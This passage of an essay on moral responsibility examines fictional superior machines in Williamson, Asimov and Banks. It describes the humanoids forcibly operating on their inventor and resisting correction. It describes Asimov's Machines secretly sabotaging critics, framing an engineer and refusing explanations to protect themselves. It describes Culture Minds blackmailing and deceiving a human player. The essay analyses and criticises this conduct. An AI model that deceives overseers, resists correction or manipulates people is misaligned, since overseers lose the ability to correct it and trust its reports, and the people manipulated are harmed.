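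Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His earlier discovery had led to a terrible war, and he built them to stop people from harming one another. He protected their central brain against tampering so that nobody could misuse it, and the same protection now keeps him out. He tries to destroy the brain from a distance and fails. The humanoids then operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, with no wish to fight them. Underhill, who doesn't want the same operation, assures them that he is perfectly happy.

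The story supports the view that responsibility stays with the people who build a machine. The humanoids understand that Underhill wants to keep his business, but nothing he says could change what they do. They respond to one kind of reason and ignore the rest, so they are poor candidates for blame. Sledge chose their goal and then made it impossible to correct. The second decision was worse, because many inventors give a machine a badly worded goal, but most can fix it when they notice.

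Williamson assumes that the machines are sincere and almost never make a mistake. Machines clever enough to run whole planets might well know that people meant something else by "guard", but Sledge built them to follow the directive, whatever he had meant by it.

A critic could also say that Sledge did not do this alone, since millions of customers signed. The first customers had a real choice, although each probably wanted only help with the housework. Underhill has much less choice. Within hours of his objection, his bank refuses him credit, and he learns that the humanoids have taken over the company that delivers his stock. If he signed after that, his signature would hardly count as consent.

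The humanoids explain themselves to anyone who asks. They answer every question Underhill puts to them courteously, but the answers don't help him because he cannot act on what he learns.

### Small harms on purpose

Isaac Asimov's robots may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They must also obey orders and protect themselves, unless this conflicts with the first rule. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that Williamson's directive makes the same basic points, but Asimov's picture of life under the machines is much more hopeful.

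In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four Machines, one for each region, plan the world's economy. War and famine have ended. Engineers developed the Machines in ten steps, using each thinking machine to design a better one. No human can now check the Machines' work.

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small failures. The steel industry has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine is falling behind. He asks a Machine why, and it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He then discovers that men connected with the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, whose powerful members resent taking orders from Machines. Byerley decides that these members are disobeying the Machines on purpose. He plans to outlaw the Society and remove its members from every responsible job.

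Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that disobedience would make no difference, because the Machines know how much each person disobeys and allow for it. If a Machine wants 99 tons of steel from a mill whose director always makes 10 per cent more than it tells him to, it will tell him to make 90. So if the mills produced too much steel, the Machine must have wanted them to.

Calvin thinks the Machines now apply the first rule to humanity as a whole. They judge that losing them would harm humanity more than anything else, so they are quietly easing their enemies out of power while doing each of them as little harm as possible. Nobody can know what kind of society the Machines are leading people towards. Byerley finds this horrible, while Calvin suggests it may be wonderful.

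Calvin thinks people cannot be responsible for the future because they do not control it. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say, she answers that it never had one, since climate, war and economic forces had always decided its fate. But the Machine, unlike a drought, chose to let a particular factory owner, Vrasayana, go out of business. If a person had done that to him, he would be entitled to ask why and to argue back.

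Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, is treated even more unfairly. After part of the canal caved in, the Machine's figures did not match the ones he had used. He swore that it had given him different figures the first time, but a regional official laughs this off, saying that Villafranca would hardly blame himself. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth, and the Machine deliberately put him in a moral crumple zone by arranging both the accident and the evidence against him.

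The story assumes that the Machines want only what is good for humanity and rarely miscalculate. Calvin admits that her theory is a guess, though one based on a lifetime's experience with robots. If the Machines were protecting themselves for their own sake, their critics would still lose their jobs, and the Machines would still be unwilling to explain. Calvin trusts them because of the first rule, but no human can check whether the rule survived ten rounds of redesign.

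A defender of the Machines could point out that Byerley, a decent man, was about to strip people of their rights for sabotage they had not committed. People in power do make such mistakes, and the Machines' harms are milder. But Byerley made this one because the Machine refused to tell him what was going on.

### Who governs the Culture

Many of Iain M. Banks's novels are about the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people and machines. It has no laws, and nobody needs to work. Enormously powerful AIs called Minds run its starships and most of its Orbitals, which are ring-shaped artificial worlds with billions of inhabitants. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes the status of people aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

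In the same essay, citizens have considerable formal power. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and each human and each machine has one vote. Before the Culture went to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority that voted against declared itself neutral.

In practice, however, a supervisory machine usually carries out the voters' decisions, while people take turns as go-betweens. Banks adds that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their passengers. Elsewhere in the essay he says that a good planned economy would need the "decisive participation" of ordinary citizens, which pretending to listen to them would not provide.

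Banks thought people hate to feel useless, so the Culture can adjust how much human supervision its factories need to match the number of people who want to do it. It would be unfair to blame a supervisor much when something goes wrong if her job exists largely for her own satisfaction.

### A player who did not know the stakes

*The Player of Games* (1988) is about Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players. He is bored and lets a drone, a small intelligent robot, help him cheat. The drone then blackmails him, which pushes him to accept an invitation from Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations. Contact wants him to visit the Empire of Azad, a cruel society that chooses its rulers through an immensely complicated game.

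Gurgeh enters the game as a foreign guest and keeps winning until he faces the Emperor. When the Emperor sees that he is going to lose, he tries to kill everyone present, and dies. The Empire collapses. Gurgeh learns only afterwards that Contact had meant his success to bring it down. The last page reveals that the drone that accompanied him on the journey was the one that had blackmailed him, in disguise. Gurgeh apparently never finds this out.

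The novel gives some support to the view that people still make their own decisions under superior minds. Nobody tells Gurgeh which moves to make, and his victories are his own. Alan Jacobs' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009) complicates this by noting that Gurgeh starts to play in the Culture's style, without a central authority on his side of the board, only after he has spent time speaking its language again. The Minds invented that language to shape how people think.

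Even if every move was Gurgeh's own, he did not choose to destroy the Empire. He is like the woman who unknowingly passed on a poisoned apple, except that what he passed on may have done good. Contact bears most of the responsibility for the Empire's fall because it knew what was at stake. Gurgeh is responsible for the cheating, since the drone tempted him but did not force him.

Banks assumes that the Minds are kind and usually right, though Jacobs notes that they do not seem to have fully understood the politics of Azad. Someone who disputes that Gurgeh decided for himself would say that his consent to the journey was worth little, because the same people had arranged both the threat and the way out of it. Contact could reply that he might have played worse or refused to go if he had known the truth, but the possibility that he would refuse made it more important to tell him.

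The drone also narrates the novel, and it admits to making up Gurgeh's thoughts where it did not know them. Readers therefore rely mostly on the machine that manipulated Gurgeh to learn how freely he chose. Their position is much like that of officials who know a plan only from a summary by the system that proposed it.

### A Mind that blames itself

The Mind in *Look to Windward* (2000) runs an Orbital called Masaq', but centuries earlier it ran a warship. During the war with the Idirans it destroyed several Orbitals to keep them out of enemy hands, killing people who were still living there, and made itself watch them die. It has looked after the residents of Masaq' devotedly ever since and still considers itself guilty.

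More recently, Contact secretly encouraged a movement for equality among the Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system. This led to a civil war in which billions died. Quilan, a Chelgrian soldier who lost his wife in that war, comes to Masaq' to avenge the dead by destroying the Mind. The Mind knows about the plot and stops it. After the Mind hands the Orbital over to a successor, the two choose to die together.

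Of the four works, Banks's most supports the view that a machine can be responsible for what it does. The Mind understood what it was doing, could have refused, and cared about the people it killed. It can also suffer, so even Sparrow, who thinks nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer, might accept that it can properly be blamed. But Banks simply gives the Mind all the abilities that philosophers doubt real machines have, and he assumes that its remorse is sincere.

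Even so, the Mind may be wrong to think itself guilty. A careful driver who hits a child may never forgive himself, although he did nothing wrong. If destroying the Orbitals saved many more lives, and there was no gentler way to save them, the Mind may have been justified. It also did not start the war. The citizens who voted to fight could foresee that their side would kill people, so they share responsibility for the deaths, while those who chose neutrality have a much better claim to innocence.

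The Mind's death is a poor way to answer for the killings. The Mind chooses its own punishment without hearing from the relatives of the dead. A surgeon who has made a fatal mistake does more good by helping the family and training others than by dying. The Mind could say in its defence that it had already spent centuries making amends.

No single Mind answers for the Chelgrian war. In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks said that the Culture got it wrong but at least admitted it, and felt horrified and guilty. The Culture justifies its interventions with statistics, and he said that this failure would be added to them and make later interventions more cautious. Statistics might show that interfering saves lives on average, but they would not show that the Chelgrians, whom Contact did not ask, had agreed to the risk as a patient agrees to an operation.

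Jacobs asks why such brilliant Minds failed to foresee the war. Either Banks was careless, he says, or the Minds are good at predicting people who speak their language and use their drugs, and much worse at predicting everyone else. If the second explanation is right, part of what looks like wisdom at home is really control. Jacobs also doubts the Minds' motives. The Culture sends an assassin that kills one of the Chelgrian conspirators with great cruelty, although nobody else is there to be frightened.

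### People who are no longer the main characters

Jacobs suspects that the Minds are less wise and less kind than they seem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, raises an objection in *Amputation of Destiny* that would apply even if the Minds were perfect. He compares them to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but he could have done it without them, so the children are only "along for the ride".

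Yudkowsky thinks people in the Culture are in the same position, because they need to be needed and the Minds don't need them. Contact's good works are supposed to give people a purpose, but the Minds could do that work better and faster. Contact might also one day have nobody left to rescue.

He is open to greater minds existing eventually, but he would prefer people to become more intelligent gradually first and then decide for themselves what other minds to create. Until then, he wants the first superintelligence to have no experiences, if possible, so that no new person takes over as the main character. This seems unlikely to be enough, because a machine that felt nothing could still make every important decision and leave people with just as little to do.

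The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), thinks that the Minds do make all the important decisions. People are left with games and hobbies, which he considers too optional to give a life meaning. Contact gives them meaning by letting them spread freedom to other societies, but this turns those societies into copies of the Culture. A character in another novel suspects that the Culture wants machines to run every civilisation. If so, Contact's human agents may be serving a purpose without knowing it, as Gurgeh was.

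Heath goes too far when he concludes that the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself". Doctors train more doctors, but that is not medicine's only purpose. One of Heath's readers makes the similar point that every culture tries to pass on its way of life. Heath is more convincing when he suggests that the Culture is not a neutral judge of when to interfere. Intelligent machines run it, and it intervenes to stop politicians who think only human experience matters.

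One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* argues that people need the Minds to protect them from others who want power. This is a good reason to have strong guardians, but a weaker reason to let them do everything else as well.

The same reader argues that people would remain useful through trade, even if the Minds were better at everything. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, while a person can make only one widget or one gadget. To make one widget, the Mind gives up two gadgets, while the person gives up only one, so the person should make widgets. Another reader replies that this argument fails if the resources that support the person could support another Mind. Even if the argument holds, adding one widget to hundreds gives a person little purpose in life.

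Banks has a better answer in *Look to Windward*. A composer called Ziller asks the Mind that runs Masaq' whether it could write music as good as his, and it says that it could. When he asks what the point of his own work is, the Mind describes people who struggle up a mountain and find others picnicking at the top who came by aircraft. The climbers have still achieved something. The residents of Masaq' seem to agree that some things are worth having for real, since they trade favours for seats at Ziller's concert even though they could experience it in a perfect simulation.

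The comparison suits music and mountain climbing, where the effort is part of the point, but not rescue work. If a woman walks for three days to bring medicine to a village and finds that a helicopter has already delivered it, she has shown courage but has not done what she set out to do. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies most strongly to the good works meant to give people in the Culture a purpose.

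His objection and Jacobs's also weaken each other. If the Minds can blunder into starting a war that kills billions, people have the important job of questioning and sometimes outvoting them. If the Minds never make serious mistakes, that job disappears, but so does much of what worries Jacobs. People would face both problems only if the Minds made dangerous mistakes that nobody else could recognise in time, which is the situation the power authority's officials were in.

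People who no longer shape the main events are also responsible for less. A citizen of the Culture who spends four hundred years playing games, and votes against every war, can hardly do serious harm. Some would find this a relief, but Danaher fears this condition, in which machines treat people well and people do little that matters.

### What stories can and cannot test

In the same interview, Banks called stories and games "rehearsals for life". Readers can work out which facts their judgement depends on by imagining the story with one fact changed. If Contact had told Gurgeh about its plan and he had gone anyway, most readers would probably hold him partly responsible for the fall of the Empire. If the humanoids had left alone anyone who asked, Sledge might seem like a benefactor.

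Stories can also expose hidden assumptions. Someone who wants a machine to keep people safe may not think to add that people should be free to take some risks, but probably would after reading "With Folded Hands". Villafranca's case makes it harder to believe that a small harm done for a good purpose needs no explanation.

Readers' reactions depend partly on how an author tells the story. A witty drone presents the fall of Azad as the end of a cruel regime, but a widow from the Empire might describe it as an attack by foreigners who never declared war.

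Fiction is very poor evidence of what real machines are likely to do. Asimov's Machines follow the first rule because Asimov decided they would. Yudkowsky imagines a fan of Banks who dismisses the Minds' scheming as "mere fictional evidence", but the evidence for their kindness is fictional too. Superior machines keep people alive in all four works, but this also proves nothing, because a story in which they killed everyone at the start would have little left to tell.

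Authors also need human characters whose choices matter. Jacobs observes that Contact is central to all the Culture novels because that is where the conflict is, although few citizens have anything to do with it. Minds that could bring down an empire through a game could presumably have done it another way, but that story would have had no role for Gurgeh. Fiction therefore probably exaggerates how much people would matter in a world run by superior machines.

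Fiction probably also makes the machines too easy to understand. One of Yudkowsky's readers notes that Banks had only a human brain to imagine a superintelligence with. Calvin can explain the Machines' scheme in a single conversation, and Gurgeh can follow Contact's plan once he is told about it. People might not be able to understand a real superhuman plan, even afterwards.

The power authority's plan is similar, but the case is still a story in which people have a decision to make. A real authority might let its system run the grid without requiring anyone's signature, and then there would be nobody in the three officials' position to blame.
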